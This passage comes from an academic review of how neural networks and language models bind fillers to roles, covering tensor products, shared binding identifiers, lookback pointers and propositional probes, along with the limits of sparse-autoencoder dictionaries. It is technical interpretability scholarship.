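Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, binds a filler to a role by multiplying every element of the filler's vector by every element of the role's vector, which gives a table of numbers. Let the fillers be John (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and the roles be agent (1, 0) and patient (0, 1). In the tables below, each row corresponds to an element of the filler and each column to an element of the role, and a slash separates the rows.

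- "John loves Mary": John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient = [1 0 / 0 0] + [0 0 / 0 1] = [1 0 / 0 1]
- "Mary loves John": Mary ⊗ agent + John ⊗ patient = [0 0 / 1 0] + [0 1 / 0 0] = [0 1 / 1 0]

The two sentences have different tables, even though John + Mary is (1, 1) for both and adding the two role vectors gives (2, 2) for both. Multiplying a table by the agent vector recovers the agent. Here it picks out the first column, which is (1, 0), or John, for the first sentence and (0, 1), or Mary, for the second. The same kind of recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

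Reading the tables column by column gives the vectors (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Matrix binding gives the same vectors if A copies a name into the first two places and B copies it into the last two. Any tensor product with two roles is a case of matrix binding, because multiplying a filler by a fixed role vector is a linear operation on the filler. A dictionary would therefore again find 2m features. With only a few roles, a network can use ordinary matrices to produce the same vectors as a tensor scheme, so it matters less than it seems that, as Wattenberg and Viégas note, tensor schemes do not obviously match the architecture of deep networks.

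Two vectors of 4,096 numbers each make a table of almost 17 million numbers, far too large for an activation vector of 4,096. Circular convolution compresses the table by adding up its diagonals, which wrap around at the edge. A two-by-two table has two diagonals, so [1 0 / 0 1] becomes (2, 0) and [0 1 / 1 0] becomes (0, 2), which keeps the two sentences distinct. But "John loves John" gives [1 1 / 0 0] and "Mary loves Mary" gives [0 0 / 1 1], and both compress to (1, 1). In long vectors with varied entries, such collisions usually cause only small errors, so the fillers can still be recovered approximately.

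The dictionary becomes much larger if the network multiplies two concepts together, for example the lover by the beloved, instead of multiplying each by a role. The table for x and y is then a sum of terms aᵢbⱼ(vᵢ ⊗ vⱼ), and compression turns each vᵢ ⊗ vⱼ into its own direction. This produces the m² combined directions mentioned earlier, a million of them for 1,000 names. These directions would still be related, because one linear map turns every name into its pairing with Mary, and another does the same for Sally. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that a way of factoring such features would help identify the basic ones.

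### Two clauses in one vector

The sentence "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" defeated a plain set of role-marked features. Matrix binding fares no better. With a third matrix C for verbs, it gives

r = A·(John + Bill) + B·(Mary + Sally) + C·(loves + hates)

Exchanging Mary and Sally leaves r unchanged, and so does exchanging the verbs. Tensor products fail for the same reason, since they give (John + Bill) ⊗ agent + (Mary + Sally) ⊗ patient, plus a similar term for the verbs. Compression cannot restore a difference that was absent from the table. A better autoencoder would not help either, because the vector itself does not contain the difference.

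The remedy is to index each role and each verb to a proposition. Smolensky's scheme allows products of three vectors, such as John ⊗ agent ⊗ clause 1. If clause 1 is (1, 0) and clause 2 is (0, 1), the result is a separate table for each clause. John and Mary are in the first table and Bill and Sally are in the second, so exchanging Mary and Sally changes both tables.

A dictionary trained on such vectors would contain the numbered features considered earlier, such as John as the agent of clause 1. These features would be related, because they all combine the same vector for John with a vector for a role and a vector for a clause. An eleventh clause would require only one new vector. The same list of features can therefore come from a system with reusable parts or from one without them.

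The table compares the schemes for 1,000 names and 100 verbs. The last column gives the number of ways to arrange John, Bill, Mary, Sally, "loves" and "hates" into two clauses without changing the vector.

| Scheme | Directions that involve names | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1,000 | 24 |
| Agent and patient roles, by matrix, tensor product or convolution | 2,000 | 4 |
| Agent multiplied by patient | 1,000,000 | 2 |
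| Agent multiplied by verb and patient | 100,000,000 | 1 |
| Roles indexed to two clauses | 4,000 | 1 |

### A linear map from agents to patients

Role-marked features in a real dictionary might be unrelated primitives whose labels both happen to contain "John". If they instead come from matrix binding, with A·John as the agent feature and B·John as the patient feature, then the matrix BA⁻¹ turns the agent feature into the patient feature for every name, provided A has an inverse. Wattenberg and Viégas propose looking for such a matrix, and they would count a single linear transformation that paired up enough redundant features as strong evidence for echoes.

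To run the test, a researcher would collect names that have both an agent feature and a patient feature, fit a matrix M that maps the agent directions to the patient directions for most of those names, and then apply M to the agent directions of the remaining names. A prediction counts as correct if the nearest patient feature belongs to the same name. Being close to patient features in general is not enough, because that could result from M capturing only what all patient features have in common.

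Only M's performance on held-out names is evidence of matrix binding. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, M has almost 17 million adjustable numbers, while 77 pairs of directions give it only about 315,000 values to fit. It can therefore fit any pairing of 77 features perfectly, including one that matches John as agent with Mary as patient. For the same reason, M can fail on held-out names even if the model does use matrix binding. If every name had a direction at right angles to all the others, learning where M sends 76 of them would not help predict where it sends the 77th. The researcher needs more names than the number of dimensions the names occupy, or a candidate for M taken from the model's own weights, such as the matrices of the attention heads that carry subjects and objects to the full stop.

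The test also needs two controls. The first is to check whether a constant shift predicts the patient features as well as M does. Suppose the agent features were John + a and Mary + a, and the patient features were John + p and Mary + p, where a and p are the same for everyone. The shift p − a would work for every held-out name. But a sentence with John as agent and Mary as patient would have the same sum as its reverse, John + Mary + a + p, so the features would be related without binding names to roles. The second control is to include passive sentences, which distinguish features that mark the agent from features that mark the first noun.

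An intervention must then show that the network uses the relation. In the sentence "The doctor treated the lawyer," the experimenter removes the patient feature for "lawyer" and adds, at the same strength, the direction that M predicts for the held-out noun "pilot" as a patient. If the network uses the relation, it should now answer that the doctor treated the pilot. Adding the dictionary's own patient feature for "pilot" would be a weaker test, because success would show only that this one feature affects the output.

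The intervention also has to target the right copy of a feature. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour may differ from the best one for controlling it. In their hypothetical example, each position combines a token's own vector with a transformed copy of the previous token's vector. A probe might detect toxic content from the transformed copy, but removing that copy might do little, because the current token's toxicity has more influence on the next word. Similarly, suppressing John as agent may have no effect on the model's output about John as patient.

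If M passed on held-out names and the intervention worked, the shared "John" would not exist only in the label, because the two features would be related by a rule that applies to other names and affects the model's behaviour. That would meet the liberal condition on reuse, whether or not it makes John a constituent in the strict sense. The two-clause test would still be needed, because M could work perfectly in a model with only one agent role and one patient role.

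### Tensor structure in small networks

Early searches for tensor structure in trained networks had mixed results. Wattenberg and Viégas cite "some indications" of it in recurrent networks, from 2018 work by McCoy and colleagues. They also cite "largely negative" results from *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis et al., 2022), which studied a model that matches images with captions.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, extend the work on recurrent networks. One of their networks reads a list of letters, compresses it into a single vector, and uses a decoder to write the list in reverse. They train a tensor product model to approximate that vector. The model learns a vector for each letter, a vector for each role, and a linear transformation of the summed products. They then give the model's vector to the original decoder. If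 the decoder still writes the correct list, the model has captured the information the decoder needs.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of roles. With two-ended roles, which give a letter's distance from both ends of the list, the decoder got at least 99.98 per cent of the lists right in each of ten networks. When every letter had the same role, so that the representation was an unordered bag, accuracy was poor. McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in three other architectures and on two other tasks. With two-ended roles, average accuracy was at least 97 per cent in all twelve combinations of architecture and task. One of these architectures was a transformer whose decoder received only one position's vector, so that vector had to hold the whole list.

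Two results count against the explanation that the model fits well only because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. A scheme that defined 729 roles by each letter's neighbours did worse than the 21 two-ended roles, despite having more parameters. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, the unordered bag fit well. So a good fit required ordered roles only when the network's task depended on order. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the networks' vectors have tensor product structure, not that the networks compute tensor products.

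### Shared parts in language models

Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor products to vectors from larger models, using the one-clause sentences from their autoencoder experiment, which were built from 77 nouns and 5 verbs. The fit accounted for 64 to 74 per cent of the variance in the language models' vectors at the full stop, and for 90 to 94 per cent in embedding models. They then derived a sparse autoencoder from the fitted tensor product, without training. The derived feature for "actor as subject" extracts whatever fills the subject role and compares it with the vector for "actor". The feature for "actor as object" uses the same noun vector with a different role. For the three language models, these derived features matched their concepts 95 to 99.9 per cent of the time, at least as well as the features learned by unsupervised autoencoders.

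This shows that role-marked features can come from shared parts, but not that they do. The tensor product for the language models used 256 numbers for each filler and 4 for each role, so each product had 1,024 numbers. The sentences contain only 159 combinations of word and role, so all 159 products can be linearly independent. If they are, a linear transformation can map them to any 159 directions. A tensor product of this size could therefore fit a model with 159 unrelated role-marked features just as well.

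Held-out combinations are a better test. Zhang and McCoy removed every sentence with any of seven nouns as subject, and every sentence with any of seven others as object, before fitting tensor products to three embedding models. The fit explained 95 per cent of the variance in sentences with the missing combinations and 97 per cent in other new sentences. The gap would presumably have been much larger if fitting "professor" as an object had not helped to predict it as a subject. However, similar nouns, such as "teacher", may explain some of the success, and the score does not show whether the prediction identified the right noun. The experiment also did not include the language models or test whether any network used the predicted vectors.

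A similar experiment with small recurrent networks included that check. Zhang and McCoy left out one combination of number and position for each of six positions. They then gave the tensor product's vectors for sequences with those combinations to the networks' own decoders. The output was correct 94 per cent of the time on average, and 82 per cent for the worst network.

McCoy and colleagues report comparable generalisation in language models. They fitted a tensor product to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and found that it also worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. They argue from this that language models do not store each combination of word and role as a separate atom. Of the published results discussed here, this is the closest to the linear-map test, but it concerns activation vectors, not the entries of a trained dictionary. An autoencoder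 could still split or blend the shared parts in ways that hide the relation.

They also edited the representation of a network that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. They report that the network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is the right kind of evidence for the condition on meaning and causation, because the edit keeps the same words and changes only one role.

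Zhang and McCoy's own intervention is less informative about binding. They used the fitted tensor product to calculate how a model's activations would change if "linguist" replaced "actor" as the subject. Applying these changes had almost exactly the same effect on the output as copying real activations from one prompt to another. But the swap changes only the noun, not the role, so it would also work if "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject" were unrelated atoms.

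### Roles that a dictionary finds or misses

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes dictionary features that could be tested directly. Its autoencoder has 1,024 features and was trained on sentences in which one person gives something to another. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was much more active when the name was the indirect object than when it was the subject. But the indirect object is also the word the model has to produce next in this task, so a feature for "Mary as recipient" could just mean that the model is about to write "Mary". Sixteen names are also too few to fit a general map in a space of 768 dimensions.

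Role can also be confused with word order. In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject always comes before the object, so a feature for "actor as subject" might only record that the actor came first. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, separated role from order by using active sentences, passive sentences and other constructions for three pairs of nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse". A linear probe on the last token's vector distinguished agent from patient 97.5 to 98.9 per cent of the time in three language models, so these vectors record who did what to whom.

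When the probe learned from two pairs of nouns and had to classify the third, its accuracy at that position fell to 28 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. This looks like evidence against shared roles, but a tensor product does not predict that such a probe should transfer. The vectors for "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" differ by

(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient)

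For a driver and a passenger, the first factor is driver − passenger. A probe that has learned doctor − nurse will respond to this difference only as far as the two are similar, and if they point in roughly opposite directions, it will be wrong more often than right. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this reversal to the probing setup, because it appeared in every kind of activation they tested. At the noun's own position, the probe transferred with only 59 to 64 per cent accuracy. A random 16-dimensional projection of the vector did about as well, so this is weak evidence for a general agent direction.

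They mainly asked whether a dictionary built from a "Jacobian lens" captures roles. The lens gives each word in the model's vocabulary the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. They described each vector with up to 16 of these directions. The probe recovered roles from this description only 57 to 59 per cent of the time, no better than from a random projection of the same size. It recovered them 95 to 98 per cent of the time from the part of each vector that the description left out.

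This is a clear case of a vector that records roles while its list of active concepts does not. The dictionary has one direction per word, so the result is weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders, which can learn role-marked directions. The word directions can still matter to the model's use of roles. In one of the three models, removing the ten most active word directions at the noun's position cut accuracy on questions about who did what from 99 to 74 per cent, while accuracy on a question about the nouns' professions stayed at 92 per cent. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles. Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change roles by adding a fitted direction to the vector, but that result is inconclusive because a check on their editing method failed in all three models.

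Most of this evidence comes from single-clause sentences, but McCoy and colleagues also used longer ones, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". A tensor product with only one subject role and one object role would give this sentence the same vector if "magician" and "photographer" were swapped. A direct test would swap them and check whether the full-stop vector changes as clause-indexed roles predict.

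Even if the vector passed the test, the model might not use it to answer a question. In Zhang and McCoy's intervention, copying activations changed the answer at the subject's token in the early layers and at the last token of the prompt in the later ones. A model that can attend to earlier tokens does not have to store every binding in one vector.

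## Testing for binding across token positions

A transformer can represent a proposition across several token positions. In "Ann lives in Rome, Bob lives in Oslo", the vector at "Ann" can represent Ann and the one at "Rome" can represent Rome. No vector has to represent the whole fact, as long as something about the two vectors marks them as a pair. An attention head can use that mark later, when a question makes the fact relevant.

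Some evidence suggests that models work this way. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about objects in seven boxes and found that probes could not consistently recover the overall state from the final token's vector in Llama-3.1-70B. An experiment by Dawlah and colleagues provides weaker evidence. In the model where removing word directions at the noun's position damaged answers about who did what, removing them at the sentence's last token left accuracy at 99 per cent, but the word directions at the last token carried little information about roles to begin with.

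### Shared identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30b, an open language model, short texts about people and countries. One text stated that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and the question was which city Bob lives in. The word "Bangkok" is not in the text, so the model has to find the right country and then recall its capital. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it does so with "binding IDs", or shared identifiers:

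1. The model gives each pair of person and country an identifier, which does not depend on who the person is or which country it is.
2. The vector at the person's position represents the person and the identifier.
3. The vector at the country's position represents the country and the matching identifier.
4. When a question names a person, the model retrieves the country whose identifier matches that person's.

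They also proposed that the identifier is simply added to the rest of the vector. For pair number k,

vector at the person = f(person) + b(k)

vector at the country = g(country) + c(k)

The vectors b(k) and c(k) can differ as long as later layers treat them as a match. For simplicity, suppose they are equal in "Ann lives in Rome, Bob lives in Oslo", and that identifiers occupy two separate dimensions. Ann and Rome have the identifier (1, 0), and Bob and Oslo have (0, 1). Ann's identifier has an inner product of 1 with Rome's and 0 with Oslo's, so a head that compares identifiers will select Rome for Ann.

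Addition preserves the pairings here only because the items are at separate positions. If the items and identifiers were all summed in a single vector, as with the two-clause sentences, the sum would not show which person had which identifier.

### Swapping the identifiers

To test the proposal, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two identifiers. They averaged the vectors of many first countries and of many second countries, then subtracted the first average from the second, so that what was specific to each country cancelled out. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap the identifiers without changing the countries. They did the same for people.

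The table applies the four versions of the experiment to Ann and Bob. The last column gives Feng and Steinhardt's results for their own texts, as the share of answers that agreed with what the text said. (They corrected the scores for the model's general preference for some countries over others.)

| Identifiers exchanged | Ann | Rome | Bob | Oslo | Predicted home of Ann | Answers that agreed with the text |
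|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Rome | 99–100% |
| Cities only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Oslo | 0–3% |
| People only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Oslo | 0–1% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Rome | 97–99% |

The last row is the most informative because two changes that each reverse the answer cancel out when combined, as they should if only the match between identifiers matters. Damage to the vectors would not produce this pattern. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97 per cent or higher.

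Another test altered the model's information about each token's position, gradually moving the two people's vectors past each other. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not pairing each country with whichever person came just before it. The model can still base an identifier on order of appearance when creating it, but once the identifier is part of a vector, it moves with that vector.

Identifiers also worked outside the texts that produced them. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the identifiers with others from the same task or a different one. Accuracy was 88 per cent with identifiers from the same task, 80 per cent with those from a task about fruit, 71 per cent from one about coloured shapes, and 47 per cent from one about short biographies. Guessing would give 33 per cent. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they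 tested, Pythia and LLaMA, but in one question-answering task the model used a different method, which they call direct binding.

### Reading propositions from the vectors

If matching identifiers join items into facts, a researcher should be able to read the facts from the vectors without questioning the model. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, six propositions in all. They used separate probes to detect names, countries, occupations and foods at every position. They then paired each detected country, occupation or food with the name whose vector matched it best in a "binding subspace".

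To find that subspace, Feng and colleagues moved the two identifiers to their midpoint, so that the model could do no better than chance at matching people to countries. They then measured which combinations of small changes, one to a person's vector and one to a country's, made the correct answer more likely. A subspace of 50 dimensions, out of 5,120, was enough to swap bindings. It also worked for a third person, although they had found it using texts with only two people.

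The probes were trained only on simple template sentences. The table compares how often using the probes and asking the model questions recovered exactly the right six propositions.

| Text | Probes | Questions to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% |

Exact recovery is a strict test because one wrong food makes the whole set count as wrong. On the short stories, the recovered and true propositions still had an average overlap of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Some of the errors were unrelated to binding. In Spanish, for example, the food probe identified both foods in only 58 per cent of texts. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one of the same size, exact recovery fell to zero even on the templates, so the success depended on that subspace.

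In another condition, the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." The model's answers then gave the right six propositions only 7 per cent of the time, but the probes still recovered them from 98 per cent of the template texts. The bindings were therefore present even when the answers did not reflect them.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that binding lets a probe exploit the structure of propositions. Earlier probes had to test whole propositions, such as whether the chest contains the key. With 60 names and 60 countries, there are 3,600 propositions about who lives where, but a probe that uses binding only has to detect 120 items and have one general way of matching them. Constituent structure is supposed to provide this kind of reduction. But the method infers the relation from the type of item, so a country always means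 "lives in". It could not distinguish "Carol lives in Italy" from "Carol has left Italy".

### Pointers and lookbacks

An identifier at "Rome" is useful only if something at the end of the question can find it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a mechanism that does this, which they call a lookback. It resembles a pointer in a computer program, which stores the address of a piece of data instead of the data itself. For "Where does Ann live?", a lookback would run as follows:

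1. The vector at "Ann" comes to include a reference that amounts to "first person".
2. Attention copies this reference to the position of "Rome". The copy there serves as an address, and the information about Rome beside it is the payload.
3. When the question mentions Ann, attention copies the same reference to the last token, where it serves as a pointer.
4. An attention head at the last token compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier positions, finds the match at "Rome", and copies the payload forward.

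Identifiers and pointers are compatible. A shared identifier links two positions before anyone asks a question. A pointer is a copy of that identifier at a third position, and attention can use the copy to find one of the first two.

A pointer to the answer is hard to distinguish from the answer itself, since both lead to the same output. Prakash and colleagues separated them by copying the last token's vector from one text into another. Suppose the vector is copied from "Bob lives in Cairo, Ann lives in Lima" into "Ann lives in Rome, Bob lives in Oslo", and both texts end by asking where Ann lives. If the vector contains the answer, the model will output Lima. If it contains a pointer to the second city, the model will output Oslo, which is the wrong answer for both texts.

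They ran the equivalent test on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. When they copied the vector at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently named the original story's other drink, as expected if the vector held a pointer. Beyond layer 56, it named the drink from the other story in all 80 cases. The model therefore appears to replace the pointer with the answer between layers 52 and 56. Swapping the addresses and payloads at the two drinks' positions also changed which drink the model named, most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

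Retrieval in these stories took two lookbacks, which shows that one pointer can lead to another. The first lookback used the character and the container to find a reference to a drink, such as "first drink", and the second used that reference to find the word for the drink.

This is strong causal evidence, and Prakash and colleagues report matching results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. But the experiments show only how retrieval works when it succeeds in very simple stories. Every story had two characters and two containers, and the experiments used only those that the model had answered correctly.

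### Longer lists

Twenty identifiers are harder to keep far apart than two. Feng and Steinhardt found that identifiers form a continuous space, so blends and extensions of known identifiers also work. But the model confuses identifiers that are close together. In the two-dimensional example, if Oslo's identifier were (0.9, 0.1), the inner product of Ann's identifier with Oslo's would be 0.9, only slightly less than with Rome's. Feng and colleagues' matching score already failed to separate the second person clearly from the third, although swapping the two people's bindings within the subspace still worked.

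In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They compared three kinds of information that the last token could hold just before the model retrieves an answer. An adapted version of their test uses four people and four cities. In the original text, Ann is in Rome, Bob in Oslo, Cal in Lima and Dee in Cairo, in that order, and the question is about Dee. In another text, Bob is in Rome, Ann in Lima, Cal in Oslo and Dee in Cairo, and the question is about Ann. The experimenter copies the last token's vector from the second text into the first.

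| Mechanism | What the copied vector holds | New answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the group, here the second | Oslo |
| Lexical | The item in the question, here Ann | Rome |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer, here Lima | Lima |

The original answer was Cairo, so each mechanism predicts a different change. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms made up for some of this imprecision.

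The model needs the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to earlier ones. For "Who lives in Rome?", the answer comes before "Rome" in the text, so the vector at "Ann" cannot contain information about the city, and the model cannot find Ann by searching for a position that mentions Rome. It has to obtain a pointer to Ann first and then follow it. To confirm that this was a pointer and not the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied in a pointer whose target word did not occur in the original text. The model did not produce the missing word, but it did when they copied the vector from the next layer, where retrieval had already taken place.

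They then predicted the model's answers with a simple formula. The score for group i is

a broad peak centred on the positional index + a bonus if i is the lexical group + a bonus if i is the reflexive group

For Gemma 2 2B, the resulting probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale where 1 means identical. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. Removing the reflexive bonus worsened the match most when the answer was the first item in its group, and removing the lexical bonus worsened it most when the answer was the last item. This is consistent with the explanation about the direction of attention.

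Long stretches of irrelevant text also affected retrieval, and 10,000 tokens of it almost eliminated the positional signal in the first half of the list, except for the first group. *Legible Failures* (2026) is about detecting and repairing binding errors of this general kind. Its prompts supply new bindings on every trial, so remembered facts cannot explain what a probe finds in the model's internal state.

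A limit on list length doesn't by itself count against classical syntax, because Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for limited memory. But how these models retrieve a fact depends on its position in the list and on whether the answer comes before or after the item named in the question. A classical system with a small memory would hold fewer facts, but it would retrieve "Ann" and "Rome" from the same stored expression in the same way. The results therefore fit several overlapping forms of binding better than a single general form limited by memory.

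### How networks learn to bind

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on small programs with lines such as a = 5, b = a and c = b. To give the value of c, the network has to follow the chain back to 5. Some chains were four steps deep, and the programs also contained irrelevant chains. The network first guessed numbers at random, then used a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned a systematic way of following chains that kept track of the bindings across its layers. The architecture had no built-in binding operation. Partial success on such a task is poor evidence of binding, because a network can achieve it with a shortcut like the one used in the second phase.

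Large models may also learn to bind items to abstract variables. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama3-70B continues patterns. For example, the input "cat dog cat, pen cup pen, sun map" should be followed by "sun". According to Yang and colleagues, attention heads in early layers convert words into variables based on how the words are related, so "cat dog cat" becomes A, B, A. Heads in middle layers predict the next variable, here A, and heads in later layers retrieve the word currently bound to that variable. Much like an identifier, the variable has no meaning apart from its place in the pattern.

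*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained networks from scratch on a similar task. When the vocabulary was small and there were few rules, the networks first relied on simple statistics and developed the symbolic mechanism only after much longer training. Its emergence did not depend on architectural biases. This result answers part of the 1988 complaint that connectionists can only stipulate structure, because the networks acquired the structure through training. It does not show that they had to acquire that structure, which is what Fodor and McLaughlin asked for.

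### Why a dictionary can miss the relation

A sparse autoencoder's loss is a sum over separate activation vectors, so it does not depend on which vectors came from the same text. For example, across the texts "Ann lives in Rome, Bob lives in Oslo" and "Ann lives in Oslo, Bob lives in Rome", each city occurs once with identifier 1 and once with identifier 2. The eight name and city vectors could be regrouped so that both cities match Ann in one text and both match Bob in the other, without changing the loss or the best dictionary. Training therefore cannot teach the dictionary that a person's identifier should match a city's.

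The dictionary could still learn features for the identifiers, since they are directions that recur in many texts, but these features would be hard to recognise. Someone who collected the texts that most activate the feature for identifier 2 might find "Bob", "Thailand" and a green square, which have nothing in common except that each belongs to the second pair in its text. A good label would be "second pair", but they might instead label the feature "no clear meaning". If b(2) and c(2) have different directions, the dictionary would list two such features without showing that they match. The rule for matching them is in the weights of the attention heads, which the dictionary does not describe.

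Identifiers may also be a poor fit for sparse coding. A dictionary represents a vector with a few fixed directions, whereas identifiers can vary continuously. If they vary a lot from text to text, the autoencoder has to approximate them with several features or leave part of them in the reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty would remove a weak identifier, as it does any weak feature. The surviving features may carry little information about bindings. In one model that Dawlah and colleagues studied, the most active word directions included "noun", "pronoun" and "Passive", which describe grammar but not who did what.

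Feng and Steinhardt found identifiers by averaging, and Prakash and colleagues found them by learning which parts of a vector to exchange. Neither method shows how much of an identifier a trained dictionary keeps. A researcher could test this by replacing the vectors at the people and cities with the autoencoder's reconstructions. If the model still answered correctly for texts with one pair but its accuracy fell to 50 per cent for texts with two, the dictionary would have kept the items and lost the identifiers. If accuracy stayed high, the researcher could then exchange the suspected identifier features and check whether the answers reverse. Even if they did, a reader would still have to compare the features at different positions to work out which person goes with which city, unless the dictionary was trained on pairs of positions.

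### Strict and liberal marks

Binding across positions fits the strict reading better than any scheme within one vector. When the model represents that Ann lives in Rome, it has a vector for Ann at one position and a vector for Rome at another, much as a written sentence contains both words. Sharing an identifier is a physical relation between the two vectors, so it is a candidate for the relation J in Fodor and Pylyshyn's mapping. The swaps also meet the causal condition, because they change only which person is paired with which city, and they reverse the model's answers. This is better evidence than a probe alone could give that the model itself uses the division into item and identifier.

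The propositional probes nearly meet the liberal standard for binding, because one procedure recovered facts about two people from texts unlike those used to fit it. They do not meet the full condition because they do not recover roles.

Roles are also the main gap in the strict case. In the capitals task, a person can only be the one who lives somewhere and a country can only be the place, so an identifier needs to record only that the two belong together. In "Ann loves Bob, Cal loves Dee", a shared identifier would join Ann to Bob without showing who loves whom. The swaps show that one vector for Ann can serve in different pairs, but not that it can serve in different roles. Role-marked features would solve this problem, and they would not have to be duplicated for each clause. In the earlier language of 1,000 names and 100 verbs, ten clauses needed 21,000 features when every feature had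 to specify its clause. With separate identifiers for agents, patients and verbs, they need 2,100 features and 30 identifiers, and an eleventh clause needs only three more identifiers.

Two results suggest that models represent more than bare grouping. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a subspace with one index for the entity and another for the relation. Changing a model's activations within this subspace changed the output as predicted, and the subspace remained stable when the experimenters shuffled the text. Prakash and colleagues also used stories with a directed relation, in which Bob can observe Carla but Carla cannot observe Bob. The model created a further identifier for the relation and used it to retrieve information about the person observed. Because the stories had only two characters, they could not establish exactly what it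 retrieved. Comparing two four-character stories that differ only in which of two people observes the other would test the missing condition directly.

The passing results above are all for the model's vectors. They don't extend to a dictionary that describes each position separately until someone shows that its features preserve the identifiers and states the rule for matching them. To support nesting, the rule would also have to apply to whole facts. In "Cal thinks that Ann lives in Rome", one identifier can join Ann to Rome, but something else has to join that pair, as a unit, to Cal.

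## Testing for nesting and constituent order

A representation would have nesting if it joined the fact about Ann and Rome, as a unit, to Cal. Order is a separate property, and a system can have either one without the other. A ranking of tennis players has order but no nesting, because no entry is itself a ranking. A set of teams, each of which is a set of players, has nesting but no order.

The value of a subtraction expression depends on both the order and the nesting of its parts. For example, 8 − 4 equals 4, but 4 − 8 equals −4. Grouping also matters when the order is fixed, since (8 − 4) − 2 equals 2 and 8 − (4 − 2) equals 6. A network could therefore pass every test of order and still fail on nesting.

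### Position in the string and role in the sentence

Word order in a sentence mostly shows who does what, unlike in a list such as 2, 1, 7, where the position of each number is part of the content. A feature labelled "pilot as subject" could therefore track any of three things, which the sentences below distinguish.

| Sentence | The pilot comes first | The pilot is the grammatical subject | The pilot is the agent |
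|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot follows the teacher. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The teacher is followed by the pilot. | No | No | Yes |
| The pilot is followed by the teacher. | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is the teacher that the pilot follows. | No | Yes | Yes |

Passive sentences are enough to pick out the agent, but they cannot separate the first noun from the grammatical subject, because the two coincide in the first three rows. The test therefore needs the fourth sentence too. Adding "Yesterday" at the start of a sentence moves every word one place later without changing the roles or order of the two nouns, so a feature that responds to this shift is tracking absolute position.

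Dawlah and colleagues' probes could already distinguish agents from patients across active and passive sentences. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, tested descriptions of larger scenes in which several people follow or help one another. They shuffled the statements and chose at random between wordings such as "follows" and "is followed by". Each text ended with a question that listed the people in a fixed order, and the researchers took the vectors from that list, so word order could not reveal the roles.

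The polar probe is a linear map from the model's activations to a smaller space. In that space, the distance between two people's vectors should show whether a relation holds between them, and the direction from one to the other should show which relation. If "follows" has the direction (1, 0), the pilot's vector minus the teacher's should be roughly (1, 0) when the pilot follows the teacher and roughly (−1, 0) when the teacher follows the pilot.

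The probe worked fairly well on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Across five kinds of description, including family trees and spatial layouts, the rank correlation between decoded and true structure peaked at about 0.8 for whether a relation held and 0.5 to 0.7 for its type. Both correlations were close to zero for an untrained model. Unfamiliar names lowered the probe's scores much more than unfamiliar wordings did, and adding two people to a scene cut the score for agent and patient relations by more than half. Shifting an answer's vector along a relation's direction also changed the probability that the model gave that answer. These vectors therefore encode roles separately from word order, at least in small scenes. But the probe compares vectors from two positions, so these results do not show that any single dictionary feature follows the agent column of the table.

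### Order stored as magnitude

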